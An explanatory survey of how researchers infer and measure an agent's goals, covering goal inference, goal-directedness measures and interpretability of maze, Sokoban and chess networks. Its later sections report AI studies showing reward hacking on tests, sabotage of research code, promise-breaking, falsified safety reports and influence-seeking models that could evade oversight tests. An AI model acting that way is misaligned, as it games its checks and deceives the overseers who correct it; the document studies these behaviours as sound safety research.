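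### Mistakes that hide a goal and mistakes that reveal it

An observer who makes no assumptions about an agent's mistakes can learn nothing about its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. Every reward is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward was. The corridor agent could be trying to get coins and be good at it, or it could be trying to avoid them and be so bad at it that it nearly always does the opposite of what it should.

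Observing the agent in more environments can't rule out such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. They measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns a description of a competent coin-seeker into one of an incompetent coin-avoider, and takes very little extra code. Some uninformative descriptions, such as one on which a person wants to do exactly what they do, are even simpler than a reasonable account of that person's wishes and biases.

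Even if the two descriptions of the corridor agent predict the same behaviour now, they imply different behaviour if the agent stopped making mistakes, since a coin-seeker would then get every coin and a coin-avoider would get none. Knowing how engineers trained the agent doesn't show which description is right, because rewards for coins would reinforce both kinds of agent equally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that they can't derive from behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

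One such assumption is that agents choose sensible steps towards their goals but don't plan very far ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses it to infer goals from failed attempts. In the paper's model, an agent searches for a plan until it has considered a limited number of possible situations. The limit varies at random, and very long searches are unlikely. The agent carries out the best partial plan it has found, then plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens. The observer's program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and gives more weight to those that fit each new action.

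In one published example, an agent in a maze with a red gem and a blue gem wants the blue one, which is behind locked doors. It should first collect two keys from the bottom of the maze, but it uses its only key to open a door closer to the gem and gets stuck. An observer who assumed perfect planning could not explain this, because a perfect planner would have fetched the other keys if it wanted the blue gem and opened a different door if it wanted the red one. But suppose, using invented figures, that a short-sighted agent would make this move 30 percent of the time if it wanted the blue gem and 3 percent of the time if it wanted the red one. Starting from even odds, an observer who saw the move would then put the odds at 10 to 1 for the blue gem, even though the agent never gets it.

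Tan and colleagues report that their method inferred goals more accurately than earlier Bayesian methods on a range of planning problems, often with far less computation. It also needs no past successes, an advantage over the behavioural theories of goals that Scheffler criticised. But the observer has to supply a list of possible goals and a suitable model of the agent's limits. With a model that allows for bad aim, the observer can explain Ehring's bird as trying to kill, but without that allowance, wounding will fit better. The method may also mislead when the agent doesn't plan, as with the *Portia* spiders that find their way around obstacles by a simple rule.

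### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. He called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. It resembles Okasha's view that talk of goals in evolved behaviour can be useful without being literally true. Because ascribing goals can be more or less useful for prediction, researchers have tried to measure how useful it is.

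In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg compared two kinds of hypothesis about a system. If it is an agent, it acts to maximise some reward. If it is a device, it follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. The probability of an observed path τ under each kind of hypothesis is a weighted average over all the rewards R or all the rules d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R)

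p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d)

An observer who starts with even odds should call the system an agent if the first number is larger.

Langosco and colleagues, including Orseau, tried this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that a path came from an agent, whether the path led to the goal's old position or its new one. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route got about 7 percent. The method therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of ability. But Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to assign prior probabilities to goals. The grid test also modelled agents as erring only through random moves. A beginner at backgammon makes systematic mistakes, and would fit that model badly even if they were trying hard to win.

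MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random chance instead of with simple rules. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from a utility function U, which scores outcomes. For each average score that an agent could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of model agents that pursue U with different degrees of skill. The measure then takes the model agent that best predicts the real policy's choices and asks how much better it does than random guessing:

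MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the real policy, D is one of its decisions, o is what the agent can observe at that point, and n is the number of available actions. The sum is over all decisions, E_π averages over what π does, and the maximum is over the model agents π′.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model agent does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

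| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness with respect to cheese |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 92% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that never gets the cheese scores as highly as one that always does, because consistently avoiding the cheese is no more likely to happen by accident than consistently getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

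Rare success doesn't always mean a low score or a reversed goal. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of cheese in one tunnel and none in the other. A mouse that always chooses the first tunnel gets cheese only about once in 100 attempts, but it scores the full 0.69 because it always makes the better choice, and the measure doesn't depend on luck after that choice.

The measure works less well for some other failures. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. An agent in a corridor with no coin therefore scores zero for getting coins, even if it is searching for one. The salmon whose stream has dried up would also score zero for its goal. Ehring's bird can affect whether its prey dies, but if its strikes reliably wound, a utility function that rewards wounding will predict them better than one that rewards killing. The measure then has the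 same difficulty with consistent errors as the older behavioural theories.

For the corridor agent, the coin and the right-hand end get exactly the same score in training because they are always in the same place. Suppose engineers put the coin at each end half the time and treat each episode as a single choice of direction. An agent that goes right 92 percent of the time, wherever the coin is, scores 0 for the coin and 0.41 for the right-hand end. These scores show which goal predicts its behaviour better, but not that a goal is needed to predict it. The rule "go right" would predict the same choices, and Orseau's comparison with devices takes such rules into account.

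### The same reward with different instructions

The instructions a system gets during training can also affect what it learns from a reward. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to have passed. The researchers gave the model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked.

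Once the model had learned to cheat on those tasks, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with one line of the instructions changed to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour in other situations fell by 75 to 90 percent.

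The reward and the rewarded behaviour were almost the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain the difference. One explanation is that the instructions changed which goals were compatible with the training. A model that cheated without permission was presumably not doing what its users wanted, so its behaviour fitted the goal of following their wishes only when cheating was permitted. But a goal of cheating whenever possible fitted in both cases, so giving permission could have made the more harmless goal compatible with the training without guaranteeing that the model would learn it.

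## Interpreting a trained network with its specified goal in hand

Researchers who study a trained network usually know what its engineers wanted it to do. Knowing this helps them decide which behaviour counts as failure and what to look for inside the network. It can also mislead them if they find a representation of the intended goal and assume the network is pursuing it.

### Where an agent goes when it misses

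Some agents receive their goal as an input. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied agents that had to walk to a named square on a small grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A network learned to estimate the expected reward from each square for each goal. After training, the agent followed a greedy policy, always choosing the move leading to the highest estimate.

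This policy has no randomness, so for a given goal each square has exactly one successor. Arrows from every square to its successor therefore map the agent's behaviour completely. Because the grid is finite, following the arrows eventually leads back to a square already visited, and the same loop then repeats forever. Such a loop is called an attractor in dynamical systems theory. It can be a single square, for instance if the agent keeps walking into a wall. The squares whose arrows lead into an attractor are its basin of attraction. The named goal counts as an attractor because the episode ends there.

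Suppose engineers tell an agent in a seven-cell corridor to go to cell 7. It steps right from every cell except cell 4, where it steps left. It reaches the goal if it starts in cell 5 or 6, but from cells 1 to 4 it ends up moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4. Its success rate over these six starting cells is one in three, but we need to know which way it steps from each cell to work out where it goes when it fails.

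Dash also defines local goal support, the share of a goal's neighbouring squares from which the agent steps onto the goal. If this is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere else, because every route passes through a neighbour. Full support doesn't guarantee success, however. When the goal is cell 7 in the corridor, the agent steps onto it from its only neighbour, cell 6, but still fails from four of the six starting cells.

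The main experiment used an open 8-by-8 grid and 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Dash tested every combination of start and goal, allowing 16 moves for each. The average success rate was 44 percent, but individual networks ranged from 26 to 67 percent. Training more often on goals at the edge of the grid raised the average only to 46 percent. When at most half of a goal's neighbours led into it, Dash predicted that the agent would reach it from fewer than a quarter of the starting squares. This prediction was right for 92 percent of the goals that met the condition, and 93 percent of all goals with such low success met it.

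Dash then sorted 7,760 maps, one for each network and goal, including maps from a larger grid, a grid with a bottleneck and two other training arrangements.

| Type of map | Share of maps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's basin covers at least three quarters of the grid | 17.4% | 94% |
| Another basin covers at least half the grid and is larger than the goal's | 54.1% | 7% |
| Several basins divide the grid | 24.5% | 24% |
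| Other maps | 4.0% | 55% |

Most failures therefore had a definite structure. In over half of the maps, a single loop away from the goal trapped agents starting from at least half of the grid. These loops count as failures only because the goal is specified. Otherwise, a loop would look like the agent's destination, and Flint's definition of an optimising system would make it the target. Once the researcher has labelled the goal, they can use the arrows to explain why the agent misses it from a particular square.

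The map's arrows show the loop but not why the network's estimates produced it. The map organises the successes and failures, but drawing all of it takes about as much work as counting them directly by testing every start. Checking local support takes less work because it requires at most four moves per goal. The method depends on a finite set of positions and a deterministic policy, so it would need approximations for most larger systems.

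### Cheese and corners

To find out why a network prefers one move to another, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), for a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

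Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in these choices. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted the outcome with 82 percent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

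Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a grid that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared at the cheese's location. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

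Setting a single activation to a high value was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even if the cheese was somewhere else. But the edit didn't always work, just as the agent didn't always go to real cheese, and steering it to squares far from the route to the top right was harder. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

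Mini and colleagues knew what to look for because they knew that cheese earned the reward. In many of the mazes where the agent went to the corner, it was quite capable of reaching the cheese. A researcher who stopped after finding the 11 channels might have concluded, wrongly for those mazes, that the agent had cheese as its goal and was bad at reaching it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported strong evidence that the network represents a plan but very limited evidence that it searches among alternatives.

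In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's activations the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first represented an impossible short route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

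A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases when walking and 80.6 percent when pushing a box. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

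Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels held the plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square meant that a box there would go right. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels erased.

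They also worked out how the network builds a plan. It starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets, then extends both a square at a time until they meet. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it, leaving room for another route. If two routes compete at a square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't give longer paths a lower value, though a researcher might expect them to because the training reward subtracted 0.1 for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network needs fewer rounds of extension to complete it. They tested this on a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. When they started the network with both routes already extended to two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one. When they left the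 longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one.

"It takes the short route because each step reduces its reward" may therefore be a good explanation of how this mechanism arose, since the penalty probably helped training to favour it. But it is wrong about what the network compares when it chooses a route. Predictions based on the reward match those based on the mechanism in ordinary levels, but differ when someone gives the longer route a head start.

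### Winning moves that a chess network does not play

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a search through possible moves with a network that suggests which moves to consider. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that when the network plays without the search, it looks ahead in certain positions rather than relying only on patterns in the current one. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations into the network's processing of the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for squares where later moves of the winning line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions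 up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

Even when the network looks ahead, it can rank a move first in a middle layer and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer into the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, that move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, all difficult to judge without considering later moves. About 87 percent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

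They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found effects similar to those on puzzles the network solved, though somewhat smaller. They then examined how much weight each layer put on different features of a position, and found that later layers put more on safety. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

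That experiment supports the idea that a preference for safe play overrides the solution, but it doesn't establish that the change merely uncovered answers the network already had. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network also solved 34 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so playing more aggressively would probably help the network solve some of them even if it had not already found the answer. The changed network newly solved 519 puzzles, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved.

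Leela's engineers trained the network to match how often the search visited each move, rather than to solve puzzles, and the search might also have visited the quiet moves most. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the winning move, so the objective would have favoured the solution and the network was falling short of that objective. Someone who knew only that Leela was supposed to win at chess could not have ruled out a faulty objective.

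The positions had probably never come up in training, and a preference for safety is sensible in most games. The error resembles GPT-4 answering "own" instead of "owl", where an answer that is often correct replaced the right one. On puzzles that the network solved, the final layer made the complete program more efficient, so removing it would not be a good general fix.

### Can an inner state fix the goal?

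Adams's theory that an inner representation determines a system's goal seemed to offer the best answer to the case of Ehring's bird, which always wounds its prey and never kills. These experiments show how researchers could look for evidence of such a representation. They can find an inner state that varies with some outcome, then test whether it helps cause the behaviour by changing the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

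The maze network shows why this isn't enough. Its channels tracked the cheese, and editing them could redirect the agent, but the agent still went to the corner in many mazes. The network may represent the cheese while something else determines where the agent goes. To attribute a goal to the agent on a particular occasion, researchers would have to show that the representation was guiding its behaviour then.

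A better case comes from Sokoban, where Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained only on 10 by 10 grids. It solved a certain type of zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones. In large levels, activations faded as the plan grew longer, so the pieces of path never joined up. When the researchers multiplied the plan-extending weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

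This is strong evidence that the agent was trying to get boxes onto targets in the levels it failed. The multiplier contains no information about where the targets are or which way to push, so that information must already have been in the network or its input. With Ehring's bird, it was unclear whether correcting its aim would remove an obstacle or give it a new goal. Here the change only strengthened a process already leading towards the target, so it is natural to call the fading an obstacle.

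The chess network is harder to classify. One could say that it aims to win but has a habit of caution that interferes, or that it aims for safe positions and uses look-ahead to help find them. The training objective favours the winning move, but this shows only which output was a mistake by the engineers' standard. The look-ahead and the caution are both parts of the trained network that influence its moves. The evidence does not clearly favour either description, and the network may not have a single goal.

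Failing to find a representation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place, as the undiscovered cheese mechanisms in the maze network suggest. An inner state can help determine what a system's goal is even when the system fails to reach it, provided that researchers can show how the state guides behaviour and where the process breaks down.

### Explaining an action by its intended outcome

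People often explain an action by saying what the agent expected it to achieve. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to give such explanations for agents such as DQN that choose actions using learned values Q(s, a). They proved that these explanations can't in general be recovered from those values after training.

The proof uses a counterexample. An agent first moves up or down, then makes a second choice that earns either 2 or 1. The best reward is 2 on both branches, so the two first moves have the same value. Someone who sees only that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell which branch the agent expects to follow, because different futures can add up to the same total reward.

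The result is narrow, because a researcher who has all the agent's values and a simulator can still run the agent and see what it does. But the run shows what would happen now, which may differ from the outcomes that shaped the values during training. Yau and colleagues wanted to recover the outcomes from training, so they recorded extra information while the agent learned.

They call this record a belief map, H(s, a). It lists how often the agent can expect to take each action in each situation later on, with the usual discount for delay. Whenever training updates Q, it also updates H:

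H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

Here 1₍s,a₎ adds one visit for the action just taken, α is the step size, and s′, a′ and γ mean the same as in DQN's updates. In the three-step corridor that illustrated those updates, where only the last step earns a reward, the map for the first step settles at 1 for that step, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the third. Multiplying each entry by its step's reward and summing gives 0.81, the value of the first step.

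Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds throughout training if H and Q are both tables that start at zero and each action in each situation has a fixed reward. Each update is the same for both tables, so it preserves the match. The proof does not extend to neural networks, which start with random parameters, but Yau and colleagues still got useful results from the method in their experiments.

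In one of these, they compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. The weaker agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing, which explains its caution. Both agents had the same training objective, so the objective could not explain the difference between them.

The agent chooses actions using Q and never consults the map, H, which is a separate record of the expected events that Q sums up. The explanation resembles the kind Davidson wanted, with the reward as the desire and the map as the belief, but this belief plays no part in the agent's choice. "Intended outcome" is therefore a generous name for what the method finds. The method explains how the agent came to value an action but leaves open whether the agent also represents the outcome.

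### Whether people can recognise the goal

Few methods for explaining reinforcement learning address goals. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled the methods covered by three earlier surveys and sorted them by what they explain. It counted 192 papers on whole policies, 105 on single actions and only 3 on what an agent is optimising.

An explanation of an action could still help someone work out the goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with 100 participants and the game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered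 four questions for each type of explanation, and random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

| What the explanation showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent acting after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

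Only the video helped participants do better than guessing for every goal. The reward forecast's advantage came mostly from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which participants could identify from a minus sign because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the highlighted pictures, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, which suggests that the network relied on different parts of the screen from those people thought mattered for a given goal.

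Participants were often overconfident. For descriptions of the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. Their accuracy also didn't correlate with how easy they found an explanation to understand, so asking users whether an explanation makes sense is a poor way to test it.

The best explanation was also the one most like watching the agent. Towers and colleagues tested each type of explanation separately, so it is unclear how much the other methods could add for someone who can already see the agent's behaviour. The task was also easier than real debugging in one respect, because participants had a list of four goals that included the right answer.

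The study treated each agent's training reward as its goal. This is reasonable if all four agents learned what their rewards encouraged, but it would be a serious problem for an agent like the one in the maze. A participant who correctly saw that such an agent was heading for the corner would lose a mark for not naming the cheese as its goal. To test whether explanations reveal learned goals, researchers would first need independent evidence of what those goals were, for instance from moving the cheese and seeing where the agent goes.

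Rachum and colleagues suggest a way to ask about behaviour without assuming that it serves the objective. They define a behaviour measure m(π), which gives each policy π a number for how strongly it shows some pattern, such as braking too hard near cyclists. The training objective J(π) also gives each policy a number, but the two can vary separately. For the corridor agent, m could be the probability of stepping left on the first move, which is about 0.027. A researcher could then ask which training episodes or input features keep it that high, without first deciding whether the agent's goal is the coin. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to answer such questions, but have not yet built a method that does.

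## Testing whether a model aims at reward itself

Moving the coin can show whether the corridor agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. But an agent that fetched the coin from the left-hand end could be pursuing either the coin or the reward, because reaching the coin still earns the reward. To tell which, engineers would have to change what earns the reward and see whether the agent behaved differently once it had learned of the change. The corridor agent can't learn of the change because it observes only the corridor. Large language models can learn of such changes because they have read a great deal about how developers train and test AI systems, and developers can give them more to read.

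### Reward-seeking and its neighbours

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the behaviour, such as a program that assigns rewards in training, a marking program in a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use. Reward-seeking can vary with the situation. For example, a model might go by what usually pleases people in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

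A model can score highly without being a reward-seeker. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, but Højmark and colleagues do not count it as reward-seeking, because the agent did not know how it was scored. A language model that had only learned a habit of skipping difficult tests would be a similar case. Conversely, a reward-seeker would do honest, correct work and never hack if its grader rewarded only such work.

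A model could value reward for its own sake or seek it as a means to something else, such as stopping developers from modifying the model. The definition covers both kinds of model, since they behave the same way when a grader is present. They would differ if the grader could no longer affect anything else the model wanted, because a model that sought reward only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

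Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, argues that reward is only one of several similar things a model might come to pursue. Mallen, who co-wrote the behavioural selection model, distinguishes three main kinds of fitness-seeker:

- a reward-on-the-episode seeker wants high reward over the whole of the current episode;
- a return-on-the-action seeker wants training to reinforce its current action as strongly as possible;
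- an influence-seeker wants to keep influencing how the system behaves in use, even if this costs it reward.

The first two can disagree because training often reinforces an action according to the discounted rewards that follow it. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 immediately and another brings 1.05 ten steps later. The second gives the higher total for the episode. But if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the later reward counts for only 0.37, so a return-on-the-action seeker would choose the first. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, the two behave identically.

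Influence-seekers would be harder to detect. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated computer system. In theory, a reward-on-the-episode seeker would accept and set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker, like a schemer, would have a reason to decline. Training against the models that accept might therefore replace reward-seekers with influence-seekers, or teach reward-seekers not to believe the offer. Mallen presents both types as idealised and expects real models' motivations to be less clear-cut.

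### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that wants to do what developers intend. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by stating in the prompt that the grader and the users have different preferences, but a capable model may disbelieve this or treat it as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so anyone who read only its answer would have concluded that it was serving users.

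Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. Earlier work had found that models trained this way use such claims in related tasks and keep asserting them under hostile questioning.

Most of the claims were about three choices of Python style, none of which has a right answer. A programmer can build a list in one compact line (a comprehension) or with a longer loop, put text in single or double quotation marks, and write code that catches errors and carries on or code that stops at the first problem. The documents attributed preferences about these choices to four authorities: the grader that OpenAI uses in training, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The researchers invented the law, the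 "Digital Code Clarity Act", as a comparison because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

For each authority and preference, the researchers described a fictional world in which that authority held that preference. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents never showed AI systems acting on the preferences, because a model trained on them might then have copied the behaviour regardless of who preferred it.

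The comparison requires two copies of the same model. To set the grader against users, the researchers train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train the other on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the grader gap is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

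A model with only a general preference for comprehensions would use them equally often in both cases, giving a gap of zero. A positive gap means the grader's preference has more influence than the users'.

For most results, the researchers convert both rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 98 to 99.5 percent is about as large as a rise from 50 to 80 percent.

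The researchers gave the two authorities opposite preferences because a simpler test, in which the documents described only one authority's preference, had failed. In that test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could likewise treat a grader's preference as evidence of what users want. It can't do so if the documents also state that users want the opposite.

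### Checking the method on models with known aims

Before testing a model whose aims they didn't know, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on three models they had built from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published parameters. They trained one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every gap between authorities favoured the one the model was trained to please. For the model trained to please graders, the gap between grader and user was 81 percentage points on comprehensions.

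The version trained to please users gave a less convincing result. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over the user when the researchers averaged the three style choices. They note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its new aim least well. This version had also moved towards the user compared with the original. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it means that changes in the gap between grader and user are better evidence than the gap's absolute size.

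They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. These had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the programming problems. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the model built from gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model built from Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had independently reported that the gpt-oss-120b model took to hacking more strongly. The documents did not mention either model's tricks, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than how to edit test files.

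### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, and none had received safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They compared the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

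On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever of the three other authorities it was compared with. The researchers put the probability of this increase at almost exactly 1 for each pairing. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become more obedient to any authority they read about. But on a set of tasks involving ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and user probably shrank.

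Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while leaders insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to complete a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

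| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. Nearly all of the change in its behaviour came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This would make sense if the checkpoint already expected graders to care mainly about finished tasks. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent. The researchers found a similar difference between the checkpoints in a test where the model could falsify a safety report.

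Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the growing gap. Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning, so they may have recalled them better. But the gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. This is weak evidence because very few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, at most 1.1 percent on each of the ten sets of tasks the researchers had added to their original four. Neither longer reasoning nor the use of log-odds explained the growth.

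One explanation the researchers have not tested is that "grader" is closer in meaning to programming than "user" or "leadership" is. If so, a later checkpoint that thought harder about code might recall the grader's preferences more readily. They suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to code.

The results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They also depend on the assumption that reading the documents changed only the beliefs in question. The researchers did not test this by comparing the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated tasks. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, since the model might not care about graders or might have failed to recall the documents. Future models may also recognise planted beliefs, which could stop the method from working.

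### The reason acted on

Davidson's challenge was to say which of Al's two reasons for mowing his lawn he acted on. A similar question arises for a model that keeps its promise, because the grader and the leadership may both prefer honesty, and either preference could be why the model is honest. Making the two preferences conflict, while leaving the task unchanged, shows which has more influence on what the model does.

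The researchers can run this test, whereas nobody can rerun Al's morning. It gives fairly strong evidence that the late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader helped cause its choice. The checkpoint's written reasoning sometimes supported this too. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that a grader running tests would fail an unfinished task, and decided to make the promise and break it.

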